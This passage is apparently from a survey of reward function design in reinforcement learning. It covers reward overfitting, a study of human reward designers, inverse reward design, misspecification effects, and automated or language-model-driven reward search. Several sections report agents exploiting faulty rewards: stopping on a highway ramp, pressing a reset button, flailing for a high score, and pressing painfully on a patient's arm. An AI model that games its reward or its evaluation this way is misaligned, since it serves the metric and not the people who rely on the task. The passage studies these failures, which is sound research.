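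|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Function A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Function B | −0.05 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The task metric gives no credit for drinking, although the agent has to drink before it can eat. A designer may therefore want to add some reward for not being thirsty. The reward does not depend on the agent's location, so it has much less to tune than a typical robot reward.

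### What reward overfitting means

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a *learning context*. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of policies trained with reward function r in a set of contexts D. A function r₁ is *overfitted* to a narrow set D₁ if there is another function r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁)

M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is a wider set of contexts. In other words, r₁ wins where the designer tuned it and loses elsewhere. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and do badly on new ones.

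Whether a reward function is overfitted depends on the choice of D. A designer who will only ever use one algorithm in one environment loses nothing by tuning the reward to them. The problem arises when someone reuses the reward, which is common. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards. If the designer tuned such a reward with a particular algorithm component in place, and a researcher later finds that removing the component lowers performance, the drop may reflect the tuning rather than the component's value.

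### Rankings that change with the settings

For their first experiment, Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded some that clearly encoded the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and trained all the agents again. The score was the total number of steps the agent spent fed over 2,000 training episodes, so it favours reward functions that help agents learn quickly.

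If a good reward function were good in every setting, the rankings would agree. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two rankings order 56% of pairs the same way and 44% the opposite way.

They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning and three methods that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The neural network methods take longer to train, so they used only 107 reward functions for this comparison, all written by people in the study described below.

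| What changed | Functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
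| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Chance probably accounts for some of this disagreement, since with ten agents per function, two rankings from the *same* context would also differ. The paper does not give a τ for that comparison. No designer would choose many of the 5,196 functions, so their order matters little.

Chance can't explain the largest differences, because Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents for each of the functions whose scores had changed most. The table gives 90% confidence intervals for the average scores.

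| Reward function | Discount factor 0.99 | Lower discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 4,965 to 20,234 | 86,653 to 101,922 (at 0.8) |
| Function B | 91,486 to 106,754 | 2,312 to 17,580 (at 0.5) |

The two functions seem to fail for different reasons. Function A gives 1.1 more reward for being fed and not thirsty than for anything else, so it favours much the same behaviour as the task metric at both discount factors. The problem is probably in how the agent learns. If its estimates start near zero, an action it has not tried looks better than one that has already brought a one-point penalty. The agent therefore keeps trying everything until its estimates fall to a realistic level of about −1/(1 − γ). This is −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, and reaching −100 takes far more experience. Booth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

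With function B, the lower discount factor changes the best policy. A hungry agent receives −0.05 per step when thirsty and −0.1 per step when not thirsty. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying thirsty forever returns −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If the agent drinks instead and the food is five steps away, it receives −0.1 on each of six steps, which adds up to about −0.2 after discounting. The discounted reward from the food adds less than 0.02, so the agent does better by never drinking. At 0.99, staying thirsty returns −5, and the agent does much better by drinking and going to the food.

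### The function that did carry over

One reward function worked at all three discount factors. It gives −0.05 for every step the agent is hungry and 0.5 for every step it is fed, regardless of thirst. It ranked first at 0.99. In the repeat runs, it also beat the function that had ranked first at 0.8 and did at least as well as the one that had ranked first at 0.5, so ten agents per function had not been enough to find the best one. With the higher learning rate, it scored roughly 54,000, against 77,000 for the function that had ranked first at that rate.

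This function is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus a constant of 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither change affects which policy is best. The unmodified task metric, which gives no guidance about drinking, also came first among the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C, making it the reward that carried over best in this grid.

Scale still affects some algorithms. A function that gives −0.5 for hungry steps and 10 for fed ones is again just the task metric, multiplied by 10.5 and shifted by a constant. Agents trained on it scored about 300,000 with Q-learning and about 60,000 with A2C.

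A reward function with the values −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 also did far better with DDQN than with A2C. Over 5,000 episodes it scored 232,055 with DDQN, or 46 fed steps per episode, and 107 with A2C, or almost none. The gap shrank in 30 further runs, as one would expect after picking out an extreme case, but the averages were still around 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

All these results come from one small grid, but experiments on language models suggest that the problem extends to much larger systems, partly because some algorithms normalise rewards before using them. In those experiments, GRPO, GDPO and PPO produced different balances from the same three weights.

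### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning do the tuning. The participants came from four US universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty while thinking aloud. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants used the larger grid and struggled, so the other 18 used the smaller one.

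Every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of the participants added guidance. On average, they tried about four different reward functions.

Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted function described the right task using value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the rules of the grid without trial-and-error learning. They counted a function as valid in a given layout if its best policy collected as many fed steps as the best policy under the task metric. An invalid function is therefore the designer's mistake, regardless of how well an agent learns from it.

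| Position of food and water | Larger grid | Smaller grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners, easiest layouts | 10 of 12 valid | 15 of 18 valid | 83% |
| Opposite corners, hardest layouts | 4 of 12 valid | 10 of 18 valid | 47% |

The remaining 53% submitted functions that described the wrong task in at least one layout, although the instructions asked for a function that worked in all of them.

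Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting among the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on every function each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a function that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but then submitted one that scored 1,031.

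The 68% figure probably overstates overfitting. A person with four functions has three discarded ones, each with three chances to beat the final choice. The test also leaves out the algorithm the person used, so it can't distinguish someone who tuned the reward too closely to one algorithm from someone who chose badly. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, they counted 11 of 24 people (46%).

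### Scoring states and forgetting the sum

Most of the invalid functions came from one habit. About 83% of the participants ranked the four states by how good they were and gave each a number to match. Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The resulting function was

- hungry and thirsty: −1
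- hungry and not thirsty: 0.3
- fed and thirsty: −0.35
- fed and not thirsty: 1

This ranking of moments is sensible, but if it is used as a reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends.

A rough calculation shows why. Put the food nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layouts of the smaller grid. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. Suppose it sets out for the food instead and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way:

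| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |

Drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. The walk back costs slightly more than the agent gained by eating.

Avoiding thirst while hungry is worth 1.3 per step, whereas eating while not thirsty adds only 0.7. A designer who compares single moments will not notice how many steps each difference applies to. The positive sign of the 0.3 is not itself the problem. Subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers would leave drinking with a reward of zero, but the best policy would stay the same because the episode has a fixed length.

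Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might spend a long time in one state. Knowing this did not always prevent errors. Participant P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty was a mistake, since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for fed and thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty.

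P23's function is valid only when the food is close to the water. On the same assumptions as before, a trip earns about 0.67 per step when the food is three steps away, more than the 0.5 for staying and drinking. At nine steps, a trip earns about 0.48, slightly less than staying. P23 could have tested the function repeatedly in layouts with the food nearby without seeing anything wrong.

The study is limited because its participants, mostly students, spent an hour with an unfamiliar grid rather than months on a robot. The task also has an exact metric, which many real tasks lack. But the grid has only four numbers to set and no physics, so people seem unlikely to make fewer mistakes of this kind with seventeen terms in different units.

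### Four reasons for a reward to stop working

*RDA* gives a definition of reward design that helps to separate the possible causes. The best reward function R* is the one that maximizes

S(L(E, R), I)

Here E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm, and L(E, R) is the policy that the algorithm produces from reward R. I is an instruction that describes what someone wants, and S scores how well the policy follows it. Tuning finds a good R for one choice of all the other letters. It can stop being good for four reasons:

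- **Algorithm.** A different algorithm, or the same one with other settings, may fail to find the policy that the reward favours. Function A is an example.
- **Environment.** The reward may favour a different policy in the new setting, as P23's did when the food moved further away. In the point-mass model, the same weights made a near target worth reaching and a far one not.
- **Capability.** A larger or longer-trained agent may find a policy with a higher return that an earlier agent missed, and that policy may be worse at the task. In the formula this is a change in L, but it causes a different problem: training now works *better*, which exposes mistakes in the reward.
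- **Preferences.** The reward may suit the person who tuned it and not the people who use the agent or have to live with it.

Knox and colleagues suggest a test to help tell whether the reward or the training is at fault. It compares the return of a run in which the agent misbehaved with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the corrected run does, the reward favoured the right behaviour and training failed to find it.

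The causes can overlap. For example, the discount factor is usually a setting of the algorithm, but it also changes which policy is best, as it did for function B.

### New environments and inverse reward design

A designer cannot test a reward in every situation an agent will meet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that the agent treat the designer's weights as evidence about what the designer wanted only in the situations the designer had in mind, rather than taking the reward literally.

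In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer considers only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes across lava, for which the designer never chose a weight.

Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w* the weights that would express what the designer really wants. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

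P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

The vector φ̃ describes the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, for example how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses on average. The product w* · φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β represents how reliable the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable values of w* from w̃.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero. Because the lava weight is multiplied by this zero, every possible value fits the designer's choice equally well. The robot can therefore infer the designer's preference about grass fairly precisely but learns nothing about the designer's preference about lava.

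The robot also needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 4 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava rewards of 0, −1 and −10. The shortcut's average outcome is +0.33, so a robot that maximizes the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case among the likely weights. The shortcut's worst outcome is −6, so their robot would go around the lava.

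"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that planned with the designer's weights often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot using the designer's weights did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because it had to work backwards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

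The paper acknowledges a drawback of planning for the worst case, which is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The method also requires solving a planning problem many times and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

The later study by Booth and colleagues supports the main idea, since many more people wrote valid functions for easy layouts than for hard ones. But it also casts doubt on the details, because one participant in six wrote a function that was invalid even in the easy layouts, and the mistakes were not random, since most people made the same one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a simple model of error and left systematic mistakes for future work.

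Recent experiments show that adding something to an environment can break a reward, even if nothing is removed. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used automated search to choose twelve parameters of a reward that was based on an agent's internal needs. The researchers then retrained the agent with one extra action that reset those needs without penalty. Learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained with PPO on the task reward alone.

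The same researchers had earlier seen this with a reward they designed by hand. Agents learned to press a newly added reset button and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned more. In that case the reward still favoured the right policy, but training settled on pressing the button because it was an easy source of reward.

Some rewards still work after the environment changes. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft still produced a good policy after the researchers added wind. An algorithm learned that reward from data, so the result is not direct evidence about hand-set weights. Wind also makes landing harder without adding a new way to collect reward, which may be why it did less damage than a reset button with no penalty.

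### Stronger agents

Designers usually tune a reward with whatever agent they have and then keep it as their agents improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how more capable agents behave when the reward is faulty. They defined a true reward for each of several simulated tasks, then trained agents on nine deliberately faulty versions of these rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

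Four of the nine faults were only in the weights. In each, the faulty reward had the same terms as the true one but gave one of them too little weight.

| Task | Term with too little weight | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Controlling cars in traffic | Lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Harm to health | No |
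| Flying a plane in an Atari game | Smooth movement | No |

The other five faults replaced a term, left one out or measured it in too few places. With four of them, the true reward fell as agents grew. In one, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic faster but meant the car never reached its destination.

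Wrong weights therefore did less damage than wrong terms in these tests, though four cases are too few for a general rule. The Atari result also depends on how one measures capability. Longer training lowered the true reward after an initial period in which both rewards rose, but a larger network did not lower it.

In the point-mass model, a slightly higher effort weight can make the agent stop moving altogether. The drops here can be just as abrupt, but they come from changing the agent while the weights stay the same. A designer who checks the reward with a small agent may therefore see no sign of a problem that appears in a larger one. Comparing the designed reward with the true reward on the behaviour of early agents would not reliably help either, since Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward later fell.

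More recent evidence comes from stronger methods of searching for rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used language models to write and revise rewards, trained robots on them, and scored the robots with the hand-designed rewards of several benchmarks. On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural, with robots flailing when they should have been walking or crawling.

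To check whether this was a failure of training, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop facing backwards and the other made it rock in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

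The researchers expect the gap between score and intention to widen as these methods improve, but they did not test this. They also did not repeat the earlier experiment, which kept one set of wrong weights and varied only the agent. Evidence on misweighting specifically still comes mainly from the four cases from 2022.

### Whose preferences count

One of Pan and colleagues' tasks, in a different category from the rest, has an agent give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The agent's reward measures only the risk to the patient's health. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the total cost to a patient with little money, and the larger networks did worse by that measure.

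They put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and of a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient with good insurance might gladly accept a treatment that uses more insulin than that. The reward therefore suits one patient but not another, and neither a better algorithm nor more training would change that.

Knox and colleagues describe the same difficulty in autonomous driving. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives, and their priorities differ from region to region. Ideally, designers might use many reward functions, or one that takes local context as an input.

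Even a term that looks neutral can contain a hidden preference. Suppose a reward is proportional to the share of the route that the car completes. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Being left halfway is also worse for a passenger going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine than for one going there for a snack.

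People agree more about whether an agent did a task than about whether it did the task well. In the 2026 benchmark study, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for task completion and 0.54 for naturalness. With only two raters, these figures are rough, but they suggest that the weights on smoothness, effort and posture, which designers often set by eye, are the most likely to reflect one person's taste.

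The person who sets the weights often has to express someone else's preferences. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) describe a typical project in which a specialist knows what good behaviour looks like but cannot write a reward function, so an engineer writes it and has to guess what the specialist wants. They judge a reward function by how closely its ranking of possible outcomes matches the specialist's. This requires no training run, so the result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, but it does depend on which specialist does the ranking.

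## Choosing terms and weights by search, preferences or language models

Designers can hand much of the tuning over to software. The table summarizes three ways of doing so.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the method outputs | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Terms, a range for each weight and a task metric | Weights and a trained policy | Whether the metric captures good behaviour |
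| Fitting to comparisons | Terms and a person's choices between pairs of runs | Weights | Which runs to compare, and whose choices to use |
| Reward code from a language model | A task description, details of the simulator, and a metric or a judge | Terms, weights and a trained policy | Whether the metric or judge rates behaviour correctly |

### Searching over weights

An automated search follows the same loop as a person tuning by hand, but a fixed score replaces watching videos:

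1. The program chooses a set of weights.
2. It trains an agent on the resulting reward.
3. It scores the trained agent on the task metric.
4. It uses all the scores so far to choose the next weights.

The agent never learns from the metric directly, so the metric can be as sparse as the designer likes. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) used this loop to train robots to navigate. The first batch of agents trained with random reward weights, and an optimization program chose the weights for later agents. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the method to four tasks with simulated walking robots, training up to 1,000 agents per search. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid had to travel as far as possible, searching over the reward weights with one algorithm gave a result 489% better than searching over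 the algorithm's own settings. The gains on simpler tasks were small.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, reduced the computation needed by testing many sets of weights in short training runs and training only the promising ones in full. Each search still used as much training as 133 full runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC. Eighty full runs for Selder and colleagues' muscle-driven arm would take 960 to 5,760 hours on one workstation.

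The table gives the median scores on the task metric, where higher is better. The wiping task has a maximum of 142.

| Task and algorithm | Default values | Search over weights | Search over algorithm settings | Search over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid walking, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Four-legged walking, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
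| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Searching over only the weights helped the humanoid a lot with SAC but did little for the other three. How the program chose the weights may not have mattered much. When Dierkes and colleagues drew them at random and used the optimizer only for the algorithm settings, the SAC humanoid still scored 5,913 and the wiping robot 134.

The best weights also depended on the algorithm's settings. In a simulated moon landing, the best weight for distance changed sharply with these settings, while the best weight for tilting stayed near zero. A joint search handles this dependence, but the weights it finds are suited to the settings found with them. A designer who copies only the weights into another project risks the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues described.

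The designer also has to supply a range for each weight. Dierkes and colleagues searched each weight from zero to the next power of ten above its default value, because they expect practitioners to know roughly how important each term is but not the exact ratios. For a new robot with no default values, the designer may have to guess even that rough scale.

The same kind of search can find a schedule of weights. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the changing weights of three motivational terms with 15 numbers and scores each schedule on the sparse task reward alone. A search takes much less computation when nothing has to be trained. *PRISM* (2026) tunes the weights of a planner for a two-armed robot. The planner simulates possible movements and picks a good one, so testing a set of weights takes one episode instead of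 a training run. *PRISM* uses *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the weights with the largest expected improvement.

### Choosing the metric

Total rewards computed with different weights are not comparable, so a search needs a separate metric. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports a project in which an AI agent tuned the reward function of a four-legged robot. Heavier weights on following the commanded speed raised the total reward to 174.1 but worsened the speed error to 0.282, compared with 0.263 at the end of the project. Increasing the stability penalties improved tracking up to a weight of −10 but ruined it at −12.

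Choosing weights by a separate metric can still produce odd behaviour. Faust and colleagues searched for weights that would make a humanoid stand up. The agent that scored best on the benchmark's standard reward jumped and fell repeatedly, while the one that scored best on height reached rose steadily but stopped just above a kneeling position.

Small changes to the metric can have large effects. Dierkes and colleagues repeated their searches with a metric that subtracted the standard deviation of the score from its average. For the SAC humanoid, the variation between episodes fell from 12% of the average to 1%, and the average distance rose slightly. Subtracting one standard deviation is also a choice of weight, since it sets how much distance the designer would give up for consistency.

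### Fitting weights to comparisons

Many designers can't write down a good metric but can tell which of two runs is better. If the reward is a weighted sum, each such choice gives information about the weights. Let x_A be the list of term totals for run A, x_B the list for run B, and w the list of weights. The returns are w · x_A and w · x_B, so a person who prefers A is asking for weights with

w · (x_A − x_B) > 0

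Software can check this without training an agent, since the two runs already exist.

The score that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed for comparing a reward's ranking with a specialist's is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC. It is a version of Kendall's τ. With P pairs in agreement, Q in disagreement and no ties,

TAC = (P − Q)/(P + Q)

Suppose a specialist ranks four spacecraft landings from A (best) to D (worst). The reward subtracts 1 per unit of fuel and 50 for a crash, and the designer must choose the bonus for landing on the pad.

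| Run | Outcome | Fuel | Return, bonus 20 | Return, bonus 50 | Return, bonus 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the pad | 60 | −40 | −10 | 10 |
| B | On the pad | 90 | −70 | −40 | −20 |
| C | Safe, beside the pad | 30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| D | Crash | 10 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| **TAC** | | | **0** | **0.67** | **1** |

The four runs make six pairs. With a bonus of 20, the reward ranks A above B, A above D and C above D, as the specialist does, but gets the other three pairs wrong, so TAC is 0. With a bonus of 50, only B and C are in the wrong order, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Any bonus above 60 gives full agreement with the specialist.

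A bonus of 1,000 would also score 1, although it would make the spacecraft burn far more fuel for a slightly better chance of hitting the pad. No comparison among these four runs could rule it out. Whether a reward gets a perfect score therefore depends on which runs the specialist sees. The score also doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from the reward.

### Tuning with and without the coefficient

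Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people tune weights. They recruited 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. One of the researchers acted as the specialist and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Each participant saw 15 of the pairs.

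Five participants, the control group, saw the return of each run under their current weights. The other six also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on everyone's final weights. Agents trained on the TAC group's weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a 30% lower mental workload.

The result is encouraging but comes from very few people. The control group's average was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. If that is the standard error of the mean across five participants, only one person's weights ever worked, and they worked every time. One more participant like that would have doubled the group's average. Participants also adjusted the weights almost as often with the score (44 times on average) as without it (50 times).

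Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had software fit the weights. TAC only counts pairs, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, and an optimizer gets no indication of which way to move. Their *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with the average of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how steep the curve is. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the optimizer can improve the score gradually.

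The loss curve levels off, which limits the influence of any one pair. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a pair that the weights rank badly wrong keeps a strong influence on them, so a few mistaken choices, or choices that depend on something the terms do not measure, can distort the result.

On Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC weights landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% with cross-entropy weights, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained with the simulator's default hand-designed reward succeeded in every run. Fitting weights to 148 choices worked about as well as tuning them by hand with TAC.

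### Fast, aggressive and timid drivers

The same study fitted weights in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, the software learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the others fixed. Soft-TAC raised it from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. The trained agents then drove all 552 cars in the game:

| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
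|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The 1,429 preferences used to set these weights came from comparing lap times, so the experiment already had a task metric. A search over one weight, scored on lap time, might have found a similar value, though each value tried would have required a training run.

Driving style is a better test because no single number defines it. The researchers ranked recorded races from aggressive to timid, using signs such as collisions and time off the track, and fitted the weights on overtaking and collisions, which are both 0.5 by default. Soft-TAC learned an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision penalty near zero when the ranking favored aggressive driving, and an overtaking weight of zero and a collision penalty of 2.4 when it favored timid driving.

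The trained drivers showed the styles that the comparisons specified. The aggressive drivers collided and left the track more often than drivers with the default reward, and the timid ones did so less often. But the aggressive drivers did not finish significantly higher or attempt significantly more overtaking than the default ones, probably because colliding and leaving the track slowed them down.

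### Narrowing the weights question by question

The methods described so far assume that someone has already chosen the terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a procedure that starts by choosing the terms and then fits their weights.

The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. In a driving example, the reasons are that avoiding traffic saves time and avoiding tolls saves money. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each of these underlying objectives, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars.

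The second step removes redundant terms. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others and assigns each a measurement cost. A quantity counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, suppose fuel use and tolls together determine the total expense of a trip. If the measurement cost is 5 for the total and 1 each for fuel and tolls, the designer should include fuel and tolls and leave out the total. Both are needed to cover it. In a large diagram, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the set with the lowest total measurement cost.

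This step relies on a complete and correct diagram. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as one way to measure collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration. A reward that penalizes peak acceleration could discourage emergency braking.

In the third step, a program asks the person to choose between invented outcomes. After each answer, it discards the weights that are inconsistent with that answer. Suppose the designer knows only that a minute saved is worth between $0 and $2. The program asks whether the person would pay $10 to shorten a trip by ten minutes. If the answer is yes, a minute is worth between $1 and $2. The program then asks whether the person would pay $15 for the same saving. If the answer is no, a minute is worth between $1 and $1.50. After seven such questions, the range is less than two cents wide.

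With more terms, the remaining weights form a region in several dimensions, and the program chooses each question so that the answer cuts through the region's centre. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so ten terms would need far fewer questions than a grid search over every combination of weights.

Shi and Knox present the method as theory and report no experiments. They count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another. The program only asks questions where either answer leaves some weights in the region, so a mistake never shows up as a contradiction. If a minute is worth $1.20 and the person accidentally says no to the first question, the program discards everything above $1 and then converges on $1, however carefully the person answers afterwards. Soft-TAC handles mistakes better. Muslimani and colleagues proved that,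 for a very steep curve, random mistakes do not change the best weights as long as every choice is more likely right than wrong and some set of weights fits all the correct choices.

### Language models that write the reward

A language model can propose the terms and their weights together. Eureka, a system from 2024, works as follows:

1. The designer gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulator.
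2. The model writes several reward functions as short programs.
3. The software trains a policy on each one and scores it on the task metric.
4. It keeps the best reward and shows the model how the value of each term changed during training.
5. The model revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes an example in which a robot arm presses a button. The first eight rewards produced success rates from 0% to 89%. The best reward had terms for reaching, pressing and staying centred, and the model then adjusted it.

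Some systems don't use a metric. RDA gives frames from a video of each trained policy to a *vision-language model*, which can interpret images as well as text, and prompts it to estimate how much of the task the robot completed.

The October 2026 benchmark, BIRD, put 14 such methods into one software framework and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, and a search on the humanoid tasks took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best one, performed best on most groups of tasks, while the other five methods were hard to tell apart.

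The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching them on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarizing the feedback it receives
- using task success as the score
- testing the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the policy at the end.

They then built a simple method by starting from RDA and trying 24 variations on four tasks. One version used the vision-language model's ratings and another used the benchmark's own reward. The two versions took the top two places overall, even when the researchers excluded every task used in development. The version that used the model's ratings still depended indirectly on a metric, because the researchers used task success to choose among the 24 variations.

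### What the revisions change

Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly changed the coefficients. So after the first round, the language model worked much like a weight search, except that it had some information about what each term meant. The gains shrank from round to round.

The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to those the benchmarks' designers had written by hand. The researchers compared the two for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks, using a measure of difference that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the difference fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. A smaller difference did not predict a better policy. Many different balances apparently work for these tasks, as Selder and colleagues found for the terms that agreed in their button task.

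A search may also waste much of the information it produces. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined searches on seven tasks that require two robot hands. Of 684 candidate rewards, 77% neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt, although each had taken a full training run. The paper's alternative lets a language-model agent read the whole record, including failed rewards and the training curve of each term, before it writes the next batch. The agent can't change the scores or run the evaluation itself, so it can't tamper with its results.

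Li and colleagues' method raised the success rate on ten two-handed tasks by 29.9% and the score on running a power grid by 192.8%, both relative to the average of the methods they compared it with. Its lead over the best of those methods may be smaller.

### High scores and strange movements

The nine unnatural humanoid policies and the assistive robot that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm came from the BIRD experiments. The two people who rated the videos had co-written the paper. This matters little for the nine policies, because a flailing humanoid is easy to recognize as unnatural, but it matters more for finer judgements.

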